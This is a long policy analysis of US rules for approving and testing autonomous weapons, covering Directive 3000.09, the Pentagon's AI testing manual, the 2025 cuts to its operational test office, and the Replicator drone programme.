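Other parts of the F-35 case depend on the size of the program. The aircraft is replacing several older types, and the US military plans to fly it into the 2080s. Changing how the partner countries share costs requires the consent of everyone affected, under nearly 100 rules. The Pentagon can therefore hardly switch to another supplier. An army buying small drones can order from several companies and drop the worst, and it does not need decades of spare parts for a weapon that destroys itself on first use. It would lose much of that advantage if all those companies licensed their targeting software from the same firm.

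## The US approval rules for autonomous weapons

Three of the Pentagon's most senior officials may have to approve a weapon that picks its own targets before US forces can use it. Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter introduced this requirement in Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, signed a revised version in January 2023. This was the directive's first major update, according to Scharre (2023), who led the Pentagon group that drafted the original.

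The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can differ from weapon to weapon. A person has to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but does not have to control it by hand.

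The 2023 revision added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews. Experts told Breaking Defense that it turned a vague process into a clear procedure without placing major new limits on autonomous weapons.

### Where autonomy begins

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is intended to attack only individual targets, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular column of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. If a soldier spots a column on video and launches an attack drone at it, the drone is semi-autonomous, even if its software chooses which of those tanks to hit. If the soldier instead sends the drone to attack any tank of a certain model that it finds in a valley, the drone is autonomous.

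The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on intended use, so it can cover weapons that behave much like autonomous ones. It includes homing weapons that find their target after launch, provided that the troops' tactics make it likely that only the selected targets will be in view when the sensor switches on. But if a homing drone is launched at a column of vehicles, the column can drive away while the drone is in the air, and a bus can take its place. The drone would then be assessing a vehicle that nobody had selected, although the Pentagon had classed the drone as semi-autonomous and exempted it from the senior review.

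The directive does not apply to mines, unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons. Stand-alone software that only proposes targets seems to fall under the last exclusion. Michael Horowitz, then the official in charge of the policy, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems.

### Two weapons and four questions

Suppose the Army wants two weapons. One is a gun that shoots down rockets and small drones aimed at a barracks, watched by a soldier who can stop it. The other is an attack drone that searches a valley for armoured vehicles and dives on one by itself. The directive's flowchart has four main questions, and a "yes" to any of them exempts a weapon from a new senior review.

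| Question | Barracks gun | Attack drone |
|---|---|---|
| Does an earlier senior approval cover it, or is it only for semi-autonomous use? | No | No |
| Does it defend a staffed site or vehicle against very fast or massed attacks, with an operator supervising and only objects as targets? | Yes | No |
| Does it defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, with an operator supervising and only objects as targets? | Not needed | No |
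| Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects? | Not needed | No |
| Result | Ordinary approval | Senior review |

The gun still needs realistic tests and a legal review, and officials are supposed to record why it is exempt. The gun would lose the exemption if the Army wanted it to fire at people climbing the barracks fence.

The exemption for defensive weapons makes sense because rockets arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. But it is based on a weapon's intended targets, without regard to what the weapon might hit by mistake. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably qualify, since it defends troops against missiles and an operator can stop it. In 2003, a Patriot computer classified a British Tornado jet as a missile, and the battery shot it down, killing two airmen. An exemption therefore doesn't show that a weapon is low-risk.

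The drone needs the review, and it may need another later. The approval stops covering it if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures come to "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. The directive does not define a substantial difference. If the vendor retrains the drone every month, each change may look too small to count as substantial, but after a year the drone may behave quite differently from the one the officials reviewed.

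### What the officials must verify

Three officials must approve the weapon at each review. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior US military officer, take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the review before formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the review before fielding. Lawyers, testers and AI specialists advise them through the working group.

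The first review covers the design and the plans. The drone must be able to complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intends. If it can't, it must break off or request further input from the operator. Its design and planned use must account for risks to "non-targets", such as tractors. The officials also check that the programme has a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

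Before the officials approve the finished weapon for fielding, testers must have assessed it under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to defeat it, and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Operators must have suitable training and a display they can understand, and the programme must include a way to detect when conditions change after fielding.

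The directive sets no pass mark. Tests must meet a standard that fits the possible consequences of an attack on the wrong target, and the programme must reduce such attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". A single pass mark for every weapon would make little sense, since jamming the wrong target does less harm than hitting it with a missile. But without one, the same officials who are under pressure to field the drone must decide whether 29 flawless trials are enough or whether it needs 299.

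The testing rules apply whichever buying route a programme uses. Programmes that are not on the operational test office's oversight list must still run operational tests, but the office does not evaluate the results. The definition of fielding includes prototypes that troops use in operations, so the Army cannot avoid the second review by calling the drone a prototype.

However, buying a finished product may avoid the first review. The directive requires both reviews for a weapon that the department develops and then fields, which implies that a drone already on the market needs only the second. Officials could still refuse the drone at that point, but the vendor would already have chosen the training data and fixed the design, so changing either would be slower and more expensive.

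### Waivers and the public record

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four senior officials involved in the two reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The waiver doesn't cover the directive's separate testing rules, so the Army would still have to test the drone, but the three officials would no longer have to check that the tests were good enough.

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the defence secretary to notify Congress's defence committees of each waiver within 30 days of issuing it. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the notice to give the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The law also covers any directive that replaces 3000.09. But troops could be using the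 weapon before Congress hears of the waiver, and the law gives the committees no power to block the waiver.

The public knows little about how often officials have used the review. Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants more transparency, cites a 2019 congressional report that identified no weapon that had gone through it. At a briefing in January 2023, a Pentagon official would not comment on individual weapons. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive.

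This silence could mean that the Pentagon has proposed few weapons that need the review, because its defensive systems and guided missiles are mostly exempt, or that it has reviewed several in secret. Congress should know more than the public, because a 2024 law requires annual reports to the defence committees until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act requires the reports to cover legal reviews too.

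### What testers of AI weapons must do

The directive requires "rigorous" tests but gives little detail on how to run them on software that has learned from examples. The Department of Defense's operational test office gave more detail in *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024.

The manual separates four sets of data. Developers train a model on the first set and tune it on the second. They share the third with the testers, so both sides measure the trained model in the same way. The testers keep the fourth set to themselves. It may not contain any item from the other three, and it must include new kinds of scenes as well as familiar ones.

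The requirement for new scenes matters as much as the secrecy, because secret pictures that all came from one test range would not reveal that a drone relies on the concrete pad under the tanks there. Britain's JSP 936 only recommends collecting verification data separately.

Test plans must also include several measures of a model's performance, among them accuracy, precision and recall. Suppose the testers show the drone's software 100 tanks and 900 tractors, and it labels 90 of the tanks and 45 of the tractors as tanks.

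| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all vehicles labelled correctly | (90 + 855) / 1,000 | 94.5% |
| Recall: share of tanks it finds | 90 / 100 | 90% |
| Precision: share of its "tanks" that are tanks | 90 / 135 | 67% |

If the drone attacked everything it labelled a tank, a third of its targets would be tractors, even though the first two results look good. The manual makes this problem visible but lets each programme decide what precision is good enough.

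Testers must also assess whether operators can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice and react when it does something unexpected. Patriot crews lacked these skills in 2003. Other tests cover deliberate attacks on the AI, such as corrupting its training data or deceiving its sensors.

The manual is stricter than JSP 936 about contracts. The programme manager must make sure that testers have access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. Testers are also supposed to help shape the contract so that they can see the trained model and the vendor's training method. Under JSP 936, British teams "should consider" such access. The Pentagon's long struggle to get technical data for the F-35 shows why it helps to agree on access early.

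Testing continues after fielding. The programme manager must define in advance which events trigger new tests. Testers are to support monitoring that can detect when incoming data no longer resemble the training data and switch the system to a safer mode or an earlier version.

The manual does not cover generative AI, such as language models, or reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a high score. The test office planned to add them when test methods had matured. A drone that learned to fly and attack through reinforcement learning would still have to meet the directive's general testing rules, but its testers would have no instructions like those in the manual. Applying the manual also requires enough testers, and the Pentagon cut the operational test office's staff in 2025.

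### Guidance that buyers may not find

These rules help only if the people planning a purchase know about them. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether planners using the software acquisition pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software, would find the information they need.

Lugo and Davis invented two programmes. One used AI to combine camera images, radar and intercepted signals, and recommended targets to a person. The other used conventional software to calculate fuel-efficient flight routes. For both, they worked through the documents that officials must write during planning, such as the test strategy and the intellectual property plan. They judged whether official guidance on each of five concerns was explicit, partial or absent. If guidance was inadequate for the targeting system but adequate for the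 flight planner, the problem was probably specific to AI.

| Concern | Guidance for the targeting system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | No minimum requirements for the origin, labelling and versions of training data |
| Testing | Explicit | AI-specific criteria mostly in supplementary guidance |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data and model |
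| Updates and maintenance | Partial | No standard triggers for retraining or renewed approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | No dedicated document or review gate |

Testing did best in Lugo and Davis's assessment, but only because they counted supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's AI office. The core instructions contain little on how to accept software whose performance varies with weather, terrain and chance. An office that relied on them alone might test the targeting system the same way as the flight planner, by giving it a set of known inputs and checking its outputs against the right answers. It could then accept a model that works in clear weather but fails in fog. The ordinary guidance was generally sufficient for the flight planner.

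The study is a careful reading of policy and provides no evidence of how real programmes behave. One person with experience of defence purchasing made all the ratings, and someone else might have rated some concerns differently. The targeting system only advises a human, so the findings may not fully apply to autonomous weapons.

Lugo and Davis's list of the main governing documents also leaves out Manual 5000.101, although the manual applies to every buying route in the Pentagon's standard framework. The manual requires programmes to document their datasets and define triggers for new tests, so including it might have improved two of the "partial" ratings. But if specialists can leave it out, a busy programme office could overlook it too, which supports their argument that the guidance is too scattered. They recommend a separate AI branch of the software route, with the requirements written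 into the documents that every programme must produce.

The GAO found in an October 2026 report that Pentagon projects that use AI, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

### Ninety days to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the defense secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in the military and the intelligence agencies. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, or what any new version changed. By law, the defense secretary must tell the congressional defense committees about a change to the directive within 30 days and explain the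 reasons, so Congress should learn of a revision even if the public does not.

The memorandum does not specify which parts of the directive should change. It says that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors developed autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. It directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to adapt commercial and open-source AI. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) notes that the memorandum is also meant to protect AI systems from foreign theft and manipulation.

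There is a reasonable case for faster approval. In Ukraine, countermeasures can cancel a drone's advantage within months, so a weapon could stop working before a slow review is finished. Autonomous weapons may also be the only ones that can operate where the enemy jams radio links. The US government argued in a 2018 paper, which the Congressional Research Service summarises, that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. If that is true of a particular weapon, delaying it could lead to more deaths among civilians as well as soldiers.

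But the memorandum gives no example of a weapon that the senior review delayed. Because the Pentagon reveals so little about its reviews, outsiders cannot tell whether the three officials cause serious delays or whether contracts, funding and engineering take up the time.

The memorandum also calls for rigorous testing and gives officials 120 days to submit standard methods for it. Agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can block the use of an AI system, disable it or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Pentagon was by then in a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over autonomous weapons. Such a clause would prevent the attack drone's vendor from quietly changing software that testers had approved. If the vendor discovered a dangerous fault, the clause could also stop it from switching the drone off without officials'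 approval.

**The senator's objections.** A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. He doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis, and warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on US troops, allies and civilians. An ally could respond to a serious accident by closing its bases or airspace to US forces, so an enemy would have a reason to cause one by deceiving a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly.

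Gallego asked six questions and wanted answers by 26 June. They included how a new directive would prevent friendly fire, whether the Pentagon had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory, and whether the group in charge of autonomous warfare had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

His point about deliberate deception is strong, because ordinary accident rates are a poor measure of that risk. A drone that mistakes one bus in 10,000 for an armoured vehicle may look acceptable in trials, but an enemy who learns what confuses it can cause the mistake at will. The Patriot's history supports his concern about friendly fire, but it also shows that keeping the tests is not enough. Testers had found the fault that killed the Tornado's crew, and the Army didn't fix it. Someone must be able to reject a weapon when its test results are bad, and the senior review gives three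 people that power.

**The Coons-Reed bill.** Congress could make the review harder to remove by writing it into law, because a defense secretary can revise a directive but cannot repeal a law. On 8 June the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced a bill on autonomous weapons and military AI. Two days later the Senate Armed Services Committee, with the agreement of the Republican majority, finished a draft of the annual defense bill that largely follows it. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would make the existing senior review a legal requirement.

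The draft would also require that people be able to intervene or stop the weapons, and that the weapons record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would have to collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be the most useful provision, since missing records made faults in the Patriot and the F-35 harder to trace. An attack drone would have to transmit its record before impact, which is difficult if the enemy is jamming it.

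The committee's draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. It also makes the operational test office responsible for ensuring that these weapons work against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The provisions would take effect only if both chambers kept them in the final bill.

Tan (2026) makes a narrower proposal in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by the legal forum Just Security in July. He argues for updating the definitions instead of replacing them, and sees the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap. This matters because the definitions determine which weapons the three officials review. If a revision classed more homing drones as semi-autonomous, the Pentagon could send far fewer weapons through the review without changing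 the review's rules.

The Pentagon could speed up approval by setting officials a deadline for each decision, or by starting the review while tests are still under way. Shortening the tests would be riskier, because officials would decide just as quickly but know less about the weapon.

### International rules

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a pre-emptive ban, which the United States does not support.

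Since 2017 a formal group of government experts has considered proposals for political declarations and regulation. The convention works by consensus, so a few opponents could weaken or block any text. In November 2023 the US State Department issued a separate declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. The Congressional Research Service counted 58 endorsing states by late November 2024. The declaration is a political commitment, not a treaty, so each government still decides how its army tests and approves attack drones.

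## The 2025 cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office

The officials who approve an autonomous weapon depend on testers to tell them how it behaves. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the operational test office, which Congress had created in 1983 so that the service buying a weapon would not be the only judge of its tests. The order set up a kind of natural experiment, because if independent testing keeps faulty weapons away from troops, more faulty weapons should reach them when there are fewer testers.

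Hegseth's order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), cites an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions", meaning work that duplicated other work or that no law required. Hegseth argued that these functions made it harder to deliver weapons quickly, but gave no example of a weapon the office had delayed.

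He cut the office to 15 military staff and 30 civilians, including at most one senior executive. Other civilians were to receive dismissal notices within seven days. The senior executives went on leave immediately, and contractors had to stop supporting the office within a week. Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, became acting director.

Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year. The 96 civilian posts he abolished could provide only a small part of that, since they would have to cost over $3 million each to account for all of it. Most of the saving would have to come from contractors and test programmes, but the order contains no breakdown. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked for the analysis behind the cuts in June 2025 and says the Pentagon refused to provide it. She asked again in an August 2026 letter with Representative Donald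 Norcross, a New Jersey Democrat (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). According to the letter, the Pentagon did acknowledge that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, took part in the internal review.

### Fewer testers with more to do

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit published on 30 June, is the main evidence on what happened next. Over six months, the auditors compared staffing records from before and after the order and interviewed officials in the test office and elsewhere in the Pentagon. They also reviewed documents from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that supports the office and manages the Pentagon's raw test data.

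The office had 126 authorised civilian posts before the order and 30 in June 2025. It later regained some of them:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
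| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total of these rows | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The rows for May 2025 add up to only 89, apparently because the table omits directorates that the office abolished. Press reports give other totals because they count people instead of posts. Only 106 of the 126 posts were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) puts the staff at 94. That total includes military personnel, which is why a defence official could describe the cut as "more than 50%" when three-quarters of the civilian posts had gone.

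By January 2026 the cyber unit had nearly returned to its earlier size, while the land warfare unit had five posts, down from 19. Military Times reported that one of the abolished directorates had handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. The office had planned to extend Manual 5000.101, its instructions for testing AI, to cover generative AI and reinforcement learning. It is unclear who will do that now, though it might be the technical director, a post the office has created.

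Action officers, who assess individual weapons, told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They had particular gaps in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. This is a serious weakness when assessing attack drones meant to work despite jamming.

The action officers also lacked access to the central store of test data for about two months, because the order had stopped work on the research centre's contract. During that time, some were trying to take over programmes from dismissed colleagues. The office also lost some of its secure rooms, which made it harder to oversee classified weapons.

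Hegseth's order also lowered the office's standing. Its deputy directors had been senior executives, roughly equal in rank to two-star generals, and GAO found that their rank helped them deal with the military leaders of weapon programmes. Lower-ranking action officers now do the deputies' jobs on top of their own. The office's director told GAO of efforts to turn these jobs into senior supervisory posts. Rank matters because the office can report a fault but cannot order anyone to correct it, a problem the Patriot's testers had long before the cuts.

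### A shorter oversight list

From fiscal 2021 to 2024, the office's oversight list had between 237 and 266 programmes. In fiscal 2025 it fell 35%, from 265 to 173. The number of civilian posts fell by a much larger percentage, so the number of programmes per post rose from about two before the order to nearly four in January 2026. This is only a rough measure of workload, because some posts are administrative and a bomber takes more work to oversee than a radio.

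Some programmes came off the list because they had finished testing, merged or been cancelled. The office removed others because it decided it no longer needed to oversee them. The first group would have come off even with a full staff, so the cuts do not explain the whole drop. But the list had been stable for years, and it shrank within months of the order.

On 5 August 2025 the Pentagon told Warren that the list held 251 programmes. Two days later the test office posted a version dated 31 July with 94 fewer, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Follow up letter to the Department of Defense on weapons testing* (2025). Because of the timing, Warren and Norcross suspected that the Pentagon had deliberately given Congress an outdated figure. The discrepancy could also have come from poor coordination in an office that had just lost most of its staff.

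One of the programmes affected was the Army's new M7 rifle, which has a computerised sight. A defence official told the military news site Task & Purpose that the office dropped its assessments of the rifle's fire control, the system that helps a soldier aim, because the Army had completed "extensive" operational tests with the office's staff watching. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, points out that the office had found the rifle and sight unlikely to get through a 72-hour mission without a critical failure. Completing the tests is a reasonable ground for ending oversight if they went well, but somebody still needs to check whether the Army has fixed the reliability problem.

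The case for continued oversight is clearer for the Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, a planned successor to some of the Army's Black Hawk helicopters. The office stopped overseeing it while the Army was trying to speed up the programme before testing was complete. The office also stopped overseeing several missile-warning programmes that could supply data to Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield. The shield would need reliable sensors to avoid repeating the Patriot's mistakes of 2003.

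### Why cheap autonomous weapons may escape

As of February 2026, the list included 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on the rapid prototyping pathway. This gap in coverage predates the cuts. In fiscal 2024, Congress gave the office $10.6 million specifically to oversee more of these programmes, which are outside its formal mandate.

The law requires the office to oversee programmes above a certain cost and any others that the defence secretary designates as major, and the director may add more. Selecting programmes by cost is a sensible way to protect taxpayers, but cost is a poor measure of how dangerous an autonomous weapon is. A programme to buy cheap attack drones could fall below the threshold even if the drones sometimes misidentified buses as armoured vehicles.

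If the Army developed such a drone through the rapid prototyping pathway and the drone was not on the oversight list, any senior officials reviewing it under Directive 3000.09 would have to rely on the Army's account of its own tests, unless they asked someone else to check it. The Army's account of the Sergeant York gun's tests was more favourable than the independent office's.

Action officers told GAO they were worried that the armed services could choose the pathway to avoid operational and live-fire tests. (Live-fire tests show how well a weapon destroys its target or survives being hit.) GAO did not report that any service had done so. But the opportunity is growing. In its July 2026 assessment of weapon programmes, GAO found that the Pentagon was using the pathway more, and that some programmes had entered it with immature technology.

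Outsiders cannot readily tell which autonomous weapons are on the list today. DOT&E's web page *T&E Oversight List* (2026) links to the current version, dated 2 July 2026, but opening it requires a military access card. None of the removed programmes that Warren, Norcross and POGO singled out is an autonomous weapon, so the 2025 removals are better evidence of a general loss of oversight than of a decision to exempt autonomous weapons. For autonomous weapons, the larger concern is probably the many rapid prototypes that were never on the list.

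### The case for faster testing

Hegseth made a broader argument for accepting less scrutiny. When he announced an overhaul of Pentagon buying in November 2025, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Troops without a working defence against drones are also in danger, and a weapon that arrives two years late leaves them unprotected until then.

The trade makes most sense when the main risk is that a weapon will perform poorly or waste money. An army can buy several kinds of jammer, accept that one may fail and keep the others. But a fault in a weapon that chooses its own targets can kill civilians or friendly troops. If the Army skips a test that would have found such a fault, the fault may first appear in combat.

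Another audit supports part of the complaint about slow testing. In December 2025, GAO found that the Pentagon's test policies did not consistently follow practices that help developers deliver products quickly, and it made 13 recommendations for updating them. One such practice is involving testers early, so they find faults while the design is still easy to change. The policies for the Pentagon's two largest buying routes, which include rapid prototyping, largely left this out. The Pentagon agreed with seven recommendations, partly agreed with five, and rejected one. By August 2026 it had not addressed any of them, according to Warren and Norcross.

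The Sergeant York and the F-35 both show why it is better to find faults before production begins. Involving testers early could be even more useful for a drone with learned software, because they could ask about the training pictures before the vendor had built the system around them. But this takes more of the testers' time, since they have to follow a weapon for years instead of arriving at the end, and cutting the staff makes that harder.

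GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, and the office protected its work on cyber and space better than its other work. But there is little evidence that the office itself was delaying weapons. The F-35's TR-3 upgrade, for example, was late because of technical problems that having fewer testers would not have solved.

### Looking for the effects

Nobody has traced an accident to the cuts. GAO found a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented" shortfalls, but did not identify a weapon in which this had happened. Its assessment of that risk relies heavily on the action officers, who know the work best but had just lost many colleagues and had reason to defend their office. The staffing figures, the shorter list and the two months without data are firmer evidence because they do not depend on opinion.

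The absence of an accident is weak evidence that the cuts were harmless. Weapons in early development in May 2025 may not reach troops for years, and even then a fault may appear only in unusual conditions. The Patriot misidentified aircraft in exercises for 15 years before it shot one down in war.

Counting the faults that testers report would not settle the question either, because fewer testers may report fewer faults even when a weapon is worse. It would be better to compare the number of serious faults that troops discover after fielding with the number that testers had already found. Researchers could also compare land weapons, whose overseers permanently lost most of their posts, with cyber systems, whose overseers got nearly all of theirs back.

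Such a comparison would still be difficult. Six months after cutting the office, Hegseth began changing how the Pentagon buys weapons, so a later rise in faults might come from rushed development instead of weaker testing. Researchers would also need detailed records of testers' findings, which became harder to get in the summer of 2026.

### The public test reports disappear

According to POGO, on 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of its unclassified annual reports from its website. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, citing Bloomberg, says that Amy Henninger, the office's director, ordered the removal and moved the reports to a restricted network. Readers now officially need an access card that the Pentagon issues only to military personnel and certain civilians and contractors.

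A Pentagon official said adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of US military vulnerabilities from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern is real because a language model can read thousands of pages and connect a radar fault in one report with a shortage of spare parts in another. Unclassified facts may therefore reveal more together than separately.

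But withdrawing the reports now protects little, because they had been public for years and any foreign intelligence service that wanted them has had time to copy them. The Pentagon also did not fully withdraw them at first. On 17 August, POGO found that anyone who knew a file's address could still open it, and published its own archive. Restricting future reports would hide more from adversaries, but also from voters and outside experts who might notice a dangerous fault.

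Lockheed Martin announced that the F-35's TR-3 upgrade was complete, but the test office disclosed, in a report it later took down, that none of the upgraded jets delivered by September 2025 could fight. A company selling an autonomous weapon could make a similar announcement, and without a public test report, few people outside the government could challenge it.

The removal may also be illegal. If the annual report is classified or controlled, the law requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version with no restrictions on sharing. POGO cites another law that requires the Pentagon to post such reports on a public website. The Pentagon called the removal a "proactive measure" to strengthen security, which does not explain how it would comply with either law.

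In their letter of 12 August, Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the staff and the reports, and to answer 26 questions by 26 August. They wanted to know whether the staff cuts had shortened the oversight list, whether companies had helped choose which programmes to remove, and how the Pentagon would test those programmes. Defense News covered the letter five days after the deadline and reported no reply.

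### What Congress has required

Congress had already responded to the cuts through the defence authorisation act of December 2025. The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* now requires the defence secretary to request enough money each year for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. Until 30 September 2027, the secretary may not close, merge or weaken seven testing activities, including the cyber assessment programme and a centre that studies countermeasures. He can get an exception by sending Congress a plan and waiting 30 days.

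The act also requires the annual report to assess the testing of three efforts, regardless of changes to the rest of the oversight list. These include the command system for homeland missile defence and the Joint Fires Network, which shares targeting information among US forces. Assessing the command system restores some of the scrutiny that Golden Dome lost.

These rules protect particular activities better than they protect the office as a whole. The law leaves open how much money is enough, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Congress also ordered a report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, due within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations act becoming law. The office had not submitted it by May 2026, and in June it was still analysing its workforce and workload.

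GAO made no formal recommendations, but it suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee rapid prototypes, whether the director has enough authority over staffing and senior posts, and whether the Pentagon should have its own store of test data so that stopping a contract cannot cut off the testers again. Requiring oversight of rapid prototypes would do the most to make autonomous weapons safer, provided that Congress funded the extra staff. Adding the roughly 95 missing prototypes would lengthen the office's oversight list by more than half.

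Congress could act through the defence bill for fiscal 2027. The House version listed by Bill Sponsor has a section on the office's deputy directors. The Senate Armed Services Committee sent its own bill to the full Senate on 15 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The committee's plan would make the office responsible for how autonomous weapons perform against adapting enemies, a duty based on what a weapon does rather than what it costs. But 45 civilians could not do much of this work on top of their existing programmes.

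## The US Navy's drone boats and the Replicator programme

On 28 August 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a programme to buy autonomous systems in bulk. *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (Robertson, 2025) reports that she promised troops would have thousands of cheap drones by August 2025 and that the Pentagon would speed up its buying of such weapons in the process. Seven months earlier, Hicks had also signed the revised Directive 3000.09, which set the approval rules for autonomous weapons.

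The plan included drone boats. Between May and July 2025, as the deadline approached, more than a dozen boats stopped dead during a US Navy trial, another capsized a support boat, and boats from two vendors collided. None of these failures involved choosing a target. But the Navy bought the boats quickly, from young companies, with software that steers them without a crew, and it will probably buy many autonomous weapons the same way.

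### Thousands promised, hundreds delivered

Hicks wanted to offset China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) explains that the drones were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that the military could accept losing many. An enemy would then have no single valuable target, and might have to use an expensive interceptor on each drone.

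The Pentagon often takes more than ten years after signing a contract to get equipment to troops. In *Move Fast and Scale*, an insiders' history of Replicator, Hicks and Sherman (2026) describe several "valleys of death" where promising products fail to reach the next stage. Replicator mainly targeted the one between a working prototype and mass production.

The Pentagon asked to move $300 million from other programmes to Replicator in fiscal 2023, obtained $200 million for 2024 and requested $500 million for 2025. It chose products in batches, which included AeroVironment's Switchblade 600 attack drone and two aerial drones from the defence start-up Anduril, the Altius-600 and the Ghost-X. It also picked seven companies to supply software for controlling and coordinating the drones. The Pentagon disclosed little else, citing operational security, so outsiders cannot tell how it compared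 the candidates. Some potential vendors called the process "very disorganized and confusing".

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that some of the chosen systems were unreliable, or too expensive or too slow to make in large numbers. Others were "unfinished or existed only as a concept" when the Pentagon selected them, according to an extract in Responsible Statecraft. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could command large numbers of different drones.

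Hicks and Sherman's own example of a successful rapid purchase is the tens of thousands of mine-resistant vehicles the Pentagon bought during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Casualties among troops riding in them were about 75% lower than in Humvees. The Pentagon produced, tested and fielded the vehicles at the same time, but it relied only on proven technology, and Hicks and Sherman acknowledge that the vehicles were a ready-made solution. The example therefore supports buying finished products quickly, but offers much less support for buying unfinished autonomy software that way.

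By the August 2025 deadline, the military had received hundreds of drones instead of thousands, according to current and former officials cited by DefenseScoop (2025). Officials told MeriTalk that thousands more were on contract. The Pentagon then moved the programme from the Defense Innovation Unit, its office for buying commercial technology, to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command (The Washington Times, 2025). A second phase of Replicator, for defending against small drones, went to a separate task force.

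The Pentagon remained interested in uncrewed systems after Replicator lost its name and was moved to a different office. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to create a single manager for these systems, who would report directly to its top leadership. Puresource News put the White House's fiscal 2027 request for the autonomous warfare group at $54.6 billion, up from $225.9 million the year before, though nearly all of the increase depended on Congress passing a separate budget bill. Hicks and Sherman argue that the core of Replicator endures, and the size of the request supports their view. It also means that any weakness in how Replicator chose and tested its products could now matter on a far larger scale.

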